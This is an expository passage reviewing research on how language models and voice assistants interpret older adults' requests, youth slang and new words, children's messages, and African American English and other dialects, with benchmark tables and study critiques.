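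A message to a helper can also leave out whatever the helper already knows. A son who set up his mother's iPad doesn't need her to tell him that she has one. A message that omits this gives him enough information by Grice's standard and is incomplete only to a stranger. The participants wrote to helpers or researchers and might have added more detail for a chatbot.

For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 Chinese adults aged 59 to 84 about what they would like an AI agent to do on their phones. Of the 249 requests, 78 percent had fewer than 20 characters, which in Chinese is about one short sentence. About 38 percent lacked a necessary detail. Another 19 percent described a situation instead of an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", and 13 percent pointed to something on the screen, such as "Add this number to the blacklist". Only 18 percent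 were fully clear. When the researchers reworded a sample of the requests, two phone agents completed more of the tasks.

So people of similar ages were long-winded when reporting a fault and terse when saying what they wanted done. The task and the listener may affect length more than age does, although the two studies also differ in language and method. Zhan and colleagues didn't include younger people either. They compared the requests with those in an existing test of phone agents, where the instructions were more than five times as long because they spelled out complicated tasks in full.

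A confused picture of how older people write could also end up in training data. Sharifi and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 514 artificial messages for training other models. In their prompt, they asked for "the casual, conversational style typical of older adults", including hesitations, although they say they avoided stereotypes by not asking it to imitate a generic older adult. The messages include phrases such as "tablet thingie" and "darn thing". Two experts reviewed 50 of the messages and thought 40 were likely to have come from an older adult. That may only mean that the experts and GPT-4o share an idea of how older people sound.

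One paraphrase in the artificial data also clearly adds an assumption. In the original message, a person complains that Facebook is "not working like before" and asks how to make it normal. The paraphrase turns this into a request to go back to an earlier version or earlier settings of the app, but the person may just want it to stop crashing.

### Speaking instead of typing

Speech might suit people who find typing difficult. *Creating Opportunities* (2025) describes a health chatbot that researchers designed with older adults, who considered it essential to be able to speak to the chatbot and hear its answers. But speaking leaves less time than typing to find a word, because a voice assistant may treat a pause as the end of the request.

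According to *Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019), earlier studies that directly compared speech across age groups found that older speakers pause longer and more often than younger ones and correct themselves more. Older users also tended to talk to dialogue systems as they would to a person, while younger users more often kept to the task. Most of the studies of older users were small, and all of them used systems that predate today's chatbots.

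*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024) describes a four-week study that placed Amazon's Alexa and a custom recorder in 15 homes, with users aged 66 to 94. About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges went wrong. Speech recognition caused 154 of the 632 errors, but in 204 cases Alexa transcribed the words correctly and still misread the intent.

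Many of these errors involved ordinary English. Of 88 failed exchanges about reminders, 69 happened when someone tried to stop a ringing reminder, often by saying "Thank you" or "I got it". One woman told Alexa twice that she had taken her medicine, then tried "Cancel medicine" before succeeding with "Cancel the alert". Practice didn't help much, since the error rate stayed between 20 and 30 percent throughout the four weeks. Mahmood and colleagues had no younger comparison group, but Alexa would presumably also have misunderstood a younger person who said "I got it".

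Language models handle this kind of speech much better. In the second half of the study, the researchers connected Alexa to GPT-3.5. Few participants tried it, but it usually understood what they wanted, and most of the remaining errors came from Alexa's listening or from difficulty ending the conversation. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports that a care robot carried out 84 of 90 spoken requests correctly with a language model, compared with 44 with a system that listened for keywords. The keyword system failed on every indirect request, such as "I'm thirsty". The 90 trials used only nine instructions, all chosen by the researchers, so real conversation would probably be harder.

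People with memory problems face an additional difficulty. *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) studied a Google Home system that reminded older adults to take their medication. Seven pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, used it for 20 weeks. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 38 percent of the exchanges arose from misunderstandings. Users repeated themselves, rephrased, and explained that their schedule had changed or that they used a pill organiser, but the system couldn't use this information. Such details might have counted as over-specification in the diary study, but an assistant would need them to decide whether a reminder was still necessary. Zubatiy and colleagues have only just begun testing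 a version with a language model.

Speech recognition itself now works well for many older speakers. Researchers usually measure it by the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system replaces with others, D the number it drops, I the number it inserts, and N the number of words the person actually said. For older Dutch adults talking to a chatbot, *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) gives rates of 6 or 12 percent for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the transcripts. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports 8.6 percent for older people's spontaneous speech. About half of those errors were dropped words, often hesitations such as "um", which a model can usually do without.

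Speech recognition error rates do not rise steadily with age. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared several systems on the same recordings. Whisper models had their highest error rate on speakers aged 46 to 65, while models from the Qwen3 family had their lowest on that group. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found generally fewer errors for older groups than for the youngest, though the groups also differed in where and when researchers had recorded them. Very old speakers may be an exception. In the Chinese recordings tested for *WildElder* (2025), one system's accuracy was fairly stable between ages 70 and 85 and clearly worse after that. The system got about 17 percent of characters wrong for men and 10 percent for women.

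## Youth slang and words newer than the training data

An older person may not know the technical word for a fault, while a teenager may describe it in slang the model may not recognize. In "Storage is cooked", for example, "cooked" is a common English verb used in a sense that may have been rare in the model's training data.

### Why new words are hard

The simplest obstacle is that a model has never seen words and expressions coined after its training cutoff. A later cutoff only partly helps, because new words spread slowly. In its first year, a word may appear in only a few comment threads and one newspaper column, which gives the model very little to learn from.

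Old words with new senses cause a different problem, because the model may read them in the older sense. "Bet" can mean "agreed", and "basic" can mean dull and unoriginal. The model has seen both words many times, nearly always in the older sense, and the spelling is the same in both. An invented word such as "skibidi" avoids this problem because it has no older meaning.

A model can often infer what a new slang word means from context, because pretraining gave it a lot of practice at predicting words from the text around them. Suppose teenagers start saying "blonked" next month. A model trained this year can read "my storage is blonked, delete the apps i never open" and infer that the storage is full, because people usually delete apps to make room. From "my phone is blonked, help" it can infer that something is wrong, but not what.

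### A test on 4,271 Korean words

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Korean. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 neologisms from news, chats, video comments, online communities, spoken dialogue and reference books, and estimated the year each first appeared. Software found many of the words, and language models vetted them. A Korean-language expert checked 200 of these and confirmed that 95.5 percent were real neologisms.

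The collection covers much more than youth slang, since only about a third of its words are colloquial. One of these is *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence and is made from one syllable of each of three words. The rest come from popular culture or from public and economic life, and include a phrase for young people who are neither working nor looking for work.

Kim and colleagues tested 21 models with cutoffs between 2021 and 2026. The models had to define a word on its own, define it after reading one real sentence that used it, and choose which of four words belonged in a blank. Another language model marked the definitions, and only exact ones counted as correct. In each cell below, the first figure is for words from before the model's cutoff and the second is for later words.

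| | Define the word alone | Define it after one sentence | Fill the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models (average) | 34.7% / 11.1% | 51.7% / 31.2% | 91.1% / 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5% / 19.5% | 70.0% / 41.5% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8% / 11.2% | 62.2% / 41.8% | 92.8% / 86.4% |
| 8 open-weight models (average) | 11.1% / 1.1% | 31.4% / 15.3% | 76.5% / 59.8% |

Companies offer proprietary models only through their own services, while anyone can download an open-weight model. The open-weight models in this test were also fairly small, which probably explains much of their lower scores.

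On average, the proprietary models could define about a third of the words from before their cutoff and a ninth of the later ones. Seeing the word in a single example sentence made a large difference. Not every word had a suitable sentence, so the columns cover slightly different words, but the gain also appears when the words are held constant. On 53 words newer than its training data, GPT-5.6 Sol gave exact definitions for 23 percent without a sentence and 42 percent with one. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 11 to 42 percent on 55 words.

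The figures for these two models are rough because few words in the collection are newer than the models' early-2026 training cutoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on later blanks comes from only 22 questions. Kim and colleagues ran both models at their lowest reasoning setting, and neither is its maker's newest model.

Most requests don't require an exact definition. A rough idea of "cooked" is enough to know that the teenager wants something fixed. With one sentence of context, GPT-5.6 Sol gave partly right definitions for another 28 percent of the 53 words, so its definitions were at least partly right for 70 percent of them.

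The high scores for filling blanks are weaker evidence because a model can choose correctly by eliminating the three words that don't fit, and real requests don't come with four options. The proprietary models chose correctly 86 percent of the time even for words they couldn't define alone.

### Age, frequency and form

A model may not know a word even if the word appeared before its training cutoff. Kim and colleagues looked at five models in detail and found that each could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words from its own cutoff year. Later models catch up on older words, but by then newer ones have appeared. GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, defined 17 percent of the words from the web that first appeared that year, while GPT-5.6 Sol defined 56 percent.

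Older words might be easier simply because people have written them more often. Words that were at most a year old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of 6 documents in the researchers' collection, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues fitted them together:

change in accuracy (in percentage points) ≈ 3.5 × (extra years of age) + 5.5 × (increase in log mentions)

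The formula predicts that models will define a word about 7 points more often than a word two years newer with the same number of mentions. For words of the same age, it predicts a gain of 5.5 points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of mentions, which means nearly three times as many mentions if the logarithm is natural.

Frequency may still explain part of the age effect. The researchers counted mentions in 12.8 million documents, far fewer than a large model learns from, and older words have had more time to appear in forums and dictionaries outside that count. The researchers also caution that their count does not directly measure the models' training data.

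How a word is built also affects whether models can define it. Proprietary models defined 19.5 percent of post-cutoff words whose parts make the meaning fairly clear, but only 1.9 percent of the most opaque ones. This suggests they worked out many of the unseen words from their parts. Abbreviations leave out many of those clues. Among pre-cutoff words, the models defined 23 percent of abbreviations and 39 percent of phrases made from whole nouns.

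Slang is at a disadvantage because about half of the colloquial words were abbreviations or blends (words made from pieces of two others). Given only the word, the proprietary models could define 27 percent of colloquial words, compared with 37 percent of institutional ones. But putting the word in a sentence helped more with colloquial words, adding about 20 percentage points instead of 13.

Kim and colleagues also asked the models to identify how each word had been formed. Supplying the correct definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 points on post-cutoff words but only 3.3 on older ones. They suggest that models' existing analyses of familiar words are hard to correct. If the same were true of meanings, words like "bet" would be especially troublesome. But the test covered word structure, and some of the remaining errors are in cases where human annotators also disagree.

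In the last two tasks, the models coined words. When a model received the parts of a real neologism, it usually combined them by the same method people had used, such as blending, but it seldom produced the same word. This shows that the models have some grasp of how new words form, but it is weak evidence about how well they interpret requests.

### When the wrong answers are plausible

*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean neologisms from online news. GPT-5.4 did best overall but answered only 66 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions correctly, and the average was 47 percent. In KoAGE, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 90 percent on words from before its training cutoff and 78 percent on later ones.

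The wrong options probably explain most of the difference. Kim and colleagues had a second model check that no wrong option fitted the sentence, whereas Lee and colleagues deliberately included related words that seemed plausible in context. Most errors in KoNeoBench came from choosing one of these related words. Models usually identified what kind of thing belonged in the gap but picked the wrong one. This mistake may be harmless in a casual chat, but someone who asks for the application form for a new housing benefit needs the model to identify the right benefit.

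KoNeoBench otherwise shows much the same pattern. GPT-5.4's definitions scored 7.5 out of 10 without an example sentence and 8.7 with one. These scores include fluency and factual accuracy, so they can't be compared with KoAGE's percentages. Scores were lower for more recent words, but dropped less when the models had an example. Most of the models came out after most of the words had appeared, so Lee and colleagues argue that the drop is due to the words' rarity as well as the training cutoff.

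Neither benchmark includes old words with new senses, because it is hard to establish when a new sense caught on. The closest case in KoAGE is an acronym that spells an existing word, as in "TACO trade", where the established word can lead a model to the wrong meaning. Kim and colleagues showed that their method could find new words in English, but they didn't test the models on them. The Korean results therefore don't show how a current model would read "storage is cooked".

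### Generation Alpha slang

Two studies from 2025 examined the English slang of Generation Alpha, which both define as people born between 2010 and 2024. The models they tested are now well out of date.

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions from games, social media and videos for *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*. Mehta belonged to Generation Alpha and was at a California middle school. The researchers tested 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators, 24 volunteers aged 11 to 14 and four models on what each expression means, how its meaning changes with context, and what harm it might conceal.

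| | Meaning | Context | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models did roughly as well as the adults, and most did somewhat better on context. Parents had particular trouble with expressions less than three months old, recognising 31 percent of them.

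The gap between the children and everyone else is probably exaggerated. Mehta and Giunchiglia scored the models' answers against interpretations that Generation Alpha participants had validated, so the children's high scores partly reflect agreement within their own group. The children also saw screenshots showing where an expression had appeared, while the models' prompts contained only the expression.

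This matters most for the context score. "Let him cook" is praise when friends are admiring a skilled player, and mockery when they think someone is about to lose. A model given the conversation might tell these meanings apart. The researchers instead asked the model how the meaning might vary between gaming, social media and video sites, which tests its general knowledge of the phrase.

The study also tested moderation rather than how models follow instructions. A moderator has to notice when "let him cook" is an insult, while someone asking a chatbot for help usually has no reason to disguise what they mean. The meaning scores are more relevant, but the prompt told the models that they were looking at Generation Alpha slang, and people don't normally include that warning in a request.

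There seems to be no published retest on newer models. Current models would probably do better with these particular expressions, since GPT-5.6 Sol could define 57.5 percent of the pre-cutoff Korean words and GPT-4o only 22.1 percent. But a fair retest would also need slang from 2026. The differences were large even among older models. *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, a 2025 study of both producing and interpreting slang, found that GPT-4o consistently beat versions of the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

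Ishita and Mamidi (2025), in *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, used Google Translate, ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and DeepSeek v3 to translate more than 100 slang terms from English into Hindi. Some translations gave a word's older meaning instead of its slang meaning. One translation of "bet" used the Hindi word for a gamble, and one of "GOAT" (greatest of all time) used the word for the animal. For "This outfit is so basic", Google Translate used a word meaning "fundamental", while Gemini came closer with a word meaning "ordinary".

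They report that 89 percent of the errors involved misunderstanding cultural meaning and that the systems mistranslated 73 percent of gaming terms, but they don't give an overall score for each system. Their counts call for some caution because they give the average length of a Generation Alpha slang term as 2.9 characters in one place and 1.9 in another. Translation is also a harder test than comprehension, because a system may understand "basic" and still find no natural Hindi equivalent. ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote the English word in Hindi script, so we can't tell whether they understood it.

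### How children and teenagers write to chatbots

There is little direct evidence on whether young people use such slang with chatbots, because recent studies of children and chatbots tend to use messages that adults or language models invented. A girl who writes "skibidi" to her friends may ask a chatbot for homework help in plain English.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) used 32,555 simulated conversations about teenage mental health with 18 chatbots. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues wrote messages in a young person's style and showed them to child safety experts. In one, a 14-year-old with little money asks what to buy a boyfriend who is turning 33. The messages are mostly in lower case, with loose punctuation and personal details that matter more than the question. The style is an adult's impression of how children write, though some children may well write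 this way.

In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), the instructions for simulating a child include asking "why?" repeatedly, mentioning what an older kid said, and claiming that a parent has given permission. Like the artificial older adults who wrote "tablet thingie", these simulated children could teach a model to expect a stereotype.

The invented messages can still show how chatbots handle a certain kind of phrasing. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) draws on research showing that children often disclose harm indirectly, in the middle of a conversation about something else. In its example, a girl who wants help with her volcano homework mentions that her arm has been sore since the previous evening, explaining that her mother's boyfriend loses his temper over mistakes.

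In August 2026, Egal and Taskin sent five messages of this general kind to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the 30 replies included the sort of open question a trained child interviewer would ask. When the child reported the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognised the harm and refused to help hide it. They did much worse when the child mentioned their own situation in passing. When a child reported violence and then took it back, three of the six accepted the retraction.

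To respond well, a chatbot has to infer why the person included that detail, as with the retired woman's mention of her husband's pictures. But it is less certain what the child wants, and the child may not know. The test was small, and the researchers scored the replies themselves against a standard from professional interviewing.

Similarly, some parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) complained that the model missed a child's real motive and didn't ask about it. But they were reacting to examples that a language model had generated.

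Privacy may be one reason for the lack of real messages. Egal and Taskin point out that inspecting what children tell chatbots conflicts with laws that protect children's data. If the children and their parents consented, a diary study like the one Sharifi and colleagues ran with older adults would be a good start. Researchers would also need to give adults the same tasks to find out which habits are specific to young people.

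### Looking the word up or asking

Many chatbots can search the web, so they aren't limited to the vocabulary in their training text. Kim and colleagues tested how much searching helps with words that appeared after each model's training cutoff.

| Exact definitions | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (53 words) | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (55 words) | 11% | 42% | 65% |
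| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (46 words) | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Search helped all three models more than an example sentence did. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93 percent when partly right definitions were included. But for nine of the 46 words that were too new for all three models, none of them gave an exact definition even after searching. At least one model had defined two of those nine from an example sentence, so a chatbot would do best to use both the search results and the user's own words.

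In this test, though, the researchers specified which word to define. In an ordinary request, a model first has to detect that a word may be new or have a new meaning. This is harder with "cooked" than with "skibidi", because a model that applies the older meaning of "cooked" has nothing to trigger a search. Search may also find little about an expression that only one group of friends or one gaming community uses.

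Asking the user a question can work even when there is nothing to find online. "Is the phone full, or is it getting hot?" would clarify the teenager's request without anyone having to define "cooked". But the model still has to recognise that it is unsure. Kim and colleagues told the models to answer "don't know" instead of guessing, then counted that answer as wrong, so the scores don't show how well the models recognised which words they didn't know. For an assistant, the difference between admitting it doesn't know and confidently guessing wrong matters a great deal, especially if it is about to delete something.

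## Dialects and second-language English

Models likely have trouble with the grammar of African American English (AAE) because pretraining text contains so little genuine AAE. Speakers have used most of the dialect's distinctive grammatical forms for generations, so a later training cutoff would do little to help. A later cutoff could help more with slang, since a model may miss a slang word because the word is new.

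*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of AAE speakers at around 33 million. Speakers may shift towards standard English with strangers, and perhaps with chatbots too. The main tests of how models handle AAE use tweets, recorded interviews and rewritten exam questions, so they show what can happen when someone writes to a model in AAE, but not how often people do.

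### Grammar that is easy to misread

AAE has its own rules for verbs and negatives, and a reader who doesn't know them can come away with the wrong meaning.

| Feature | Example | Meaning | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | "My phone be dying at noon" | It regularly dies around noon | It is dying now |
| Negative concord | "Don't delete no pictures" | Don't delete any pictures | Delete some pictures |
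| "Finna" | "I'm finna reset my phone" | I'm about to reset it | I have reset it, or a typing mistake |
| Zero copula | "The storage full" | The storage is full | An unfinished sentence about the storage |

In African American English, "my phone be dying at noon" means that the phone regularly dies at noon and may need a new battery, while "my phone dying" means that it is dying now and needs a charger. "Finna" marks the immediate future, so a good assistant would tell someone who writes "my phone finna die" to back it up straight away. The dialect also has negative concord, in which several negative words express a single negation, as they do in Spanish. An agent that treated the two negatives in "don't delete no pictures" as cancelling each other out would delete pictures that their owner wanted to keep.

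Models can at least spot some of these forms when someone tells them what to look for. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 short segments from recorded interviews with speakers of the dialect. The models were given a definition and an example of each of five grammatical features, and asked whether the feature appeared in each segment. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini found every segment that contained habitual "be" or multiple negation. Most of their mistakes were false alarms. Gemini had a macro-F1 score of 84 out of 100 with reasoning on and 62 with it off, the same as GPT-4.1 mini. This task is easier than reading a request, because ordinary users don't define their grammar for the model.

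Researchers who test models on African American English (AAE) measure whether a model gets a task right, whether it favours standard wording, and how good its replies are. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Getting the task right

Lin and colleagues created a test called ReDial by hiring 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing tests of programming, maths, logic and planning. The speakers kept the numbers, conditions and technical details, so the correct answers stayed the same. Other AAE speakers checked that the text sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that nothing essential was missing. The researchers ran the models between September and December 2024.

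| Correct answers | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Average of all models | 59.7% | 52.9% |

About four fifths of the correct answers GPT-4o lost were on planning questions, which describe the steps of a job, some of which can happen at the same time, and ask how long the job takes. Its score on these questions fell from 78 percent to 31 percent. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it got 66 percent of the same AAE questions right, so it could evidently get the necessary information out of most of them. The dialect seems to have affected how the model approached the problems as well as what it understood.

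Some failures were plain misreadings. One AAE prompt contained "you gon' write a python function, python_function", where "python_function" is the name to give the function. GPT-4o treated this as a general statement instead of an instruction about the name.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar text alone could explain the losses. They added typos to the standard versions until the models' perplexity was as high as for the AAE versions. The two larger models in this check still did worse on AAE.

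It is harder to rule out that the models saw the exact wording of the original questions in training, since the questions come from well-known public tests. If they did, any thorough rewrite might reduce the number of correct answers. A fresh paraphrase in standard English would be a fairer comparison. A rewrite can also be vaguer than the original, as when "encode the answer" became "wrap it up".

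OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it lost only 2.6 points. Most leading models now work this way, so the gap may well be smaller today. ReDial measures answers to set questions, not how well an agent completes a real task for an AAE speaker.

### Why machine-made dialect can mislead

Hiring speakers is slow, so many researchers use software to rewrite the questions instead. Two teams did this in 2025 with MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and got quite different results.

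Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model convert the questions into African American English (AAE), with instructions covering 11 grammatical features. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 71.1 percent in the social sciences, from 80.4 to 68.7 in the humanities, and from 82.1 to 74.5 in science and engineering. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, converted questions with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from a linguistic atlas. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 69.2 percent when the questions were in AAE.

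Those are different models, but both teams also tested a small Mistral model of the same size. It lost 1.8 points on the questions converted by rules and about 4 to 6 points on those converted by a model, depending on the subject. The method of conversion may therefore matter as much as the dialect, although the teams also prompted the models differently.

When Lin and colleagues applied grammatical rules to the Standard English questions in ReDial, accuracy fell less than it did with the human rewrites, even at the heaviest setting. Rules like these miss phrases such as "wrap it up". They can also overuse features that speakers use only occasionally, as Multi-VALUE does deliberately.

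A language model writes more fluent African American English but may change the question's meaning. Zhou, Wan and colleagues converted their questions back to standard English and reported 93.7 percent equivalence in meaning. If that means about one question in sixteen had changed, those changes could explain a good part of the drop.

Pan and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 20 percent, but they counted only questions that a model had already answered correctly in standard English. This measure can show only losses, because it leaves out questions that the model got wrong in standard English but right in dialect. Gemma 2B, the smallest model they tested, lost 15.6 percent of its earlier correct answers when the MMLU questions were in African American English (AAE). But its overall accuracy was 34.2 percent, compared with 34.1 percent in standard English. It must have gained about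 as many correct answers as it lost, which looks more like guessing than difficulty with AAE.

The overall drops were smaller and more believable. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4o mini lost 0.7 to 2.3 points with AAE, 1.2 to 2.7 with Indian English and 1.6 to 3.1 with Singaporean English. A few rules caused much of the loss: replacing "there" with "it" (as in "it's a problem" for "there's a problem"), leaving out "is" or "are", and changing "you" to "y'all". Each accounted for at least 45 percent of the loss on the questions where it applied. Changing "you" to "y'all" hardly affects the content of an exam question, so part of the loss probably comes from sensitivity to unusual wording rather than misunderstanding.

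### Preferring standard wording

A model can also understand AAE and still revert to standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits six open models using 17,479 tweets in AAE. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English (SAE) and then back into AAE, giving three versions of every tweet.

In one test, the models labelled each version positive, negative or neutral. If a tweet and its SAE translation mean the same thing, they should get the same label. But a mismatch might come from a bad translation instead of the dialect. The researchers therefore counted only tweets for which the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label, since a translation that had lost the meaning would often change the label of the back-translation too. They call the result conditional Dialect Group Invariance, or cDGI:

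cDGI = Pr(label on AAE = label on SAE, given label on AAE = label on back-translated AAE)

Suppose a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label for 800 of 1,000 tweets. cDGI excludes the other 200. If the SAE version also gets that label for 640 of the 800, cDGI is 640 / 800 = 0.80. A score of 1 would mean that switching to SAE never changed the label. The researchers also excluded back-translations that native speakers had not judged natural.

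Four of the models scored between 0.79 and 0.87, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.58 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.53. These two low scores probably have little to do with dialect, because both models label tweets so inconsistently that they would score badly whichever two versions the researchers compared. For Llama, all three labels matched on 27.8 percent of tweets, and cDGI without the naturalness filter was 0.561. Dividing the first figure by the second (0.278 / 0.561 ≈ 0.50) shows that Llama gave the original and the back-translation the same label only about half the time, even though both are in AAE. The same calculation gives 46 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

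The other four models provide better evidence of a dialect effect. They gave matching labels to 91 to 97 percent of the AAE pairs, but to only 78 to 85 percent of the AAE-to-SAE pairs. But some translations may have softened the tone. Gemini turned one thinly disguised swear word into "nonsense", which might reasonably change a label.

In another test, each model chose between two endings to a tweet. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all tweets that began in AAE, four models chose the SAE ending 55 to 70 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63 percent of the time.

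These choices depended heavily on where the researchers split the tweets. Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 40 percent of the time with one split and 60 percent with another. The researchers attribute this to clumsy joins between the two parts, and put more weight on the probability each model assigned to each ending. By that measure, all six models favoured SAE, most strongly in tweets with constructions such as negative concord.

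None of this proves that the models misunderstand AAE. Both endings to the tweet about the dishes mean the same thing, so a model could understand the tweet and still choose the SAE one. Spelling also contributes to the preference, because a model divides its probability among several spellings of "Imma", including "Ima" and "I'ma", while "I'm going to" has one usual spelling.

A model's preference for standard English matters when people want help with their own writing. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix the typos in a text to a cousin probably wants to keep "finna". A model that changes it to "about to" acts against the user's intent, even if it understood every word.

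### Steering a model towards the dialect

The researchers behind the audit tried to reduce the preference with activation steering. They recorded each model's activations on 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts and averaged the differences. This gave them a direction, *v*, that points from SAE towards AAE. As the model runs, they add some of this direction to the activations, *h*, in four of its layers (the successive stages of its processing):

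h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength, and *w* gives more weight to the layers that matter most. To find those layers, the researchers scrambled the AAE words in the input, restored the activations one layer at a time, and looked for the layers where this moved the model furthest back towards AAE endings.

Steering raised the share of AAE endings that the models chose after AAE openings by 18 to 24 points. Fine-tuning (extra training on examples) raised it by 6 to 12. Labels for AAE and SAE versions also matched more often, by 4 to 14 points. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They thought the steered version matched the dialect better in 73 percent of judgements and the ordinary version in 10 percent. They flagged the steered version as exaggerated 5 percent of the time and the ordinary version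 35 percent of the time.

At the steering strengths the researchers chose, the side effects were mostly small. Perplexity on SAE text rose by less than 5 percent in five models but by 19 percent in Phi-3. Scores on tests of general knowledge and maths moved by 2.5 points at most. Stronger steering did more harm. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after an SAE opening 68 percent of the time, down from 89 percent.

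Only someone with access to a model's activations can steer it, and a developer would have to decide when to use steering. The researchers did not test whether steering helps a model carry out requests in AAE. More consistent labels are encouraging, but choosing more AAE endings mainly changes how the model writes.

### How good the replies are

De Timmerman and colleagues also had the models write the next turn in each of their 100 conversations, 50 times per model set-up. They gave the model a one-line summary of what the speaker would say, but not how the speaker would say it. Between 5 and 7.5 percent of the generated turns contained at least one of the five AAE features, compared with 14 percent of the turns people actually spoke. Gemini with reasoning was the best at spotting AAE and used it least.

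This does not show that AAE speakers get worse help. The models were continuing an interview as one of its participants, not answering a user's question, and there was no matching conversation in standard English. The human figure is based on only 100 turns. A linguist who was not an AAE speaker judged which generated turns were more plausible, and GPT-4.1 mini won about three quarters of its comparisons. But it also wrote the longest turns, and the longer turn won 72 percent of the comparisons that had a winner.

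Zhou, Wan and colleagues compared answers to matched questions and found that all seven models they tested explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in African American English. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations went from 40.5 to 48.5 on the Flesch scale, which uses sentence and word length and gives easier text a higher score. The higher score is still college level, but close to the last year of high school. The researchers see a possible sign of bias. But the models may simply have matched the informality of the question, and a simpler explanation can be better. The Flesch score doesn't measure whether an explanation left out anything the reader needed.

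In a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, cited by Lin and colleagues, speakers of English dialects judged chatbots' replies to dialect more negatively than replies to standard English.

Reward models may be one reason why assistants favour standard English. De Timmerman and colleagues cite Mire and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models scored answers in African American English (AAE) lower and pushed conversations towards standard English even when the user wrote in AAE. If two answers are equally useful but the reward model scores the standard one a point higher, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 73 percent that people will prefer the standard answer. Over many rounds of post-training, a mild preference like this can lead an assistant to strongly favour standard English.

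This could happen even if the human raters didn't dislike AAE. If they rarely saw good answers written in AAE, the reward model may have learned to associate good answers with standard English. That bias would affect what the assistant writes but might not affect how well it understands AAE, which would fit Gemini's results.

Many AAE speakers may not want answers in AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which Black users felt alienated both when writing tools failed to recognise AAE and when the tools imitated it. In another study they cite, AAE-speaking raters liked a chatbot less the more AAE features it used.

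### Training models on more kinds of English

Similar questions arise with other varieties of English. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Indian customer who asks a company to "prepone" a delivery, meaning to bring it forward. The researchers expect a modern model to understand this but to reply in American English.

Further training on text from 18 varieties of English did not reliably help three small open models read dialect. The text totaled about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and after training on it, the models were taught again to follow instructions. On a set of language tasks that a program had rewritten in African American English, Qwen's score rose from 56 to 66 percent, Llama's barely changed, and Gemma's fell from 53 to 44.

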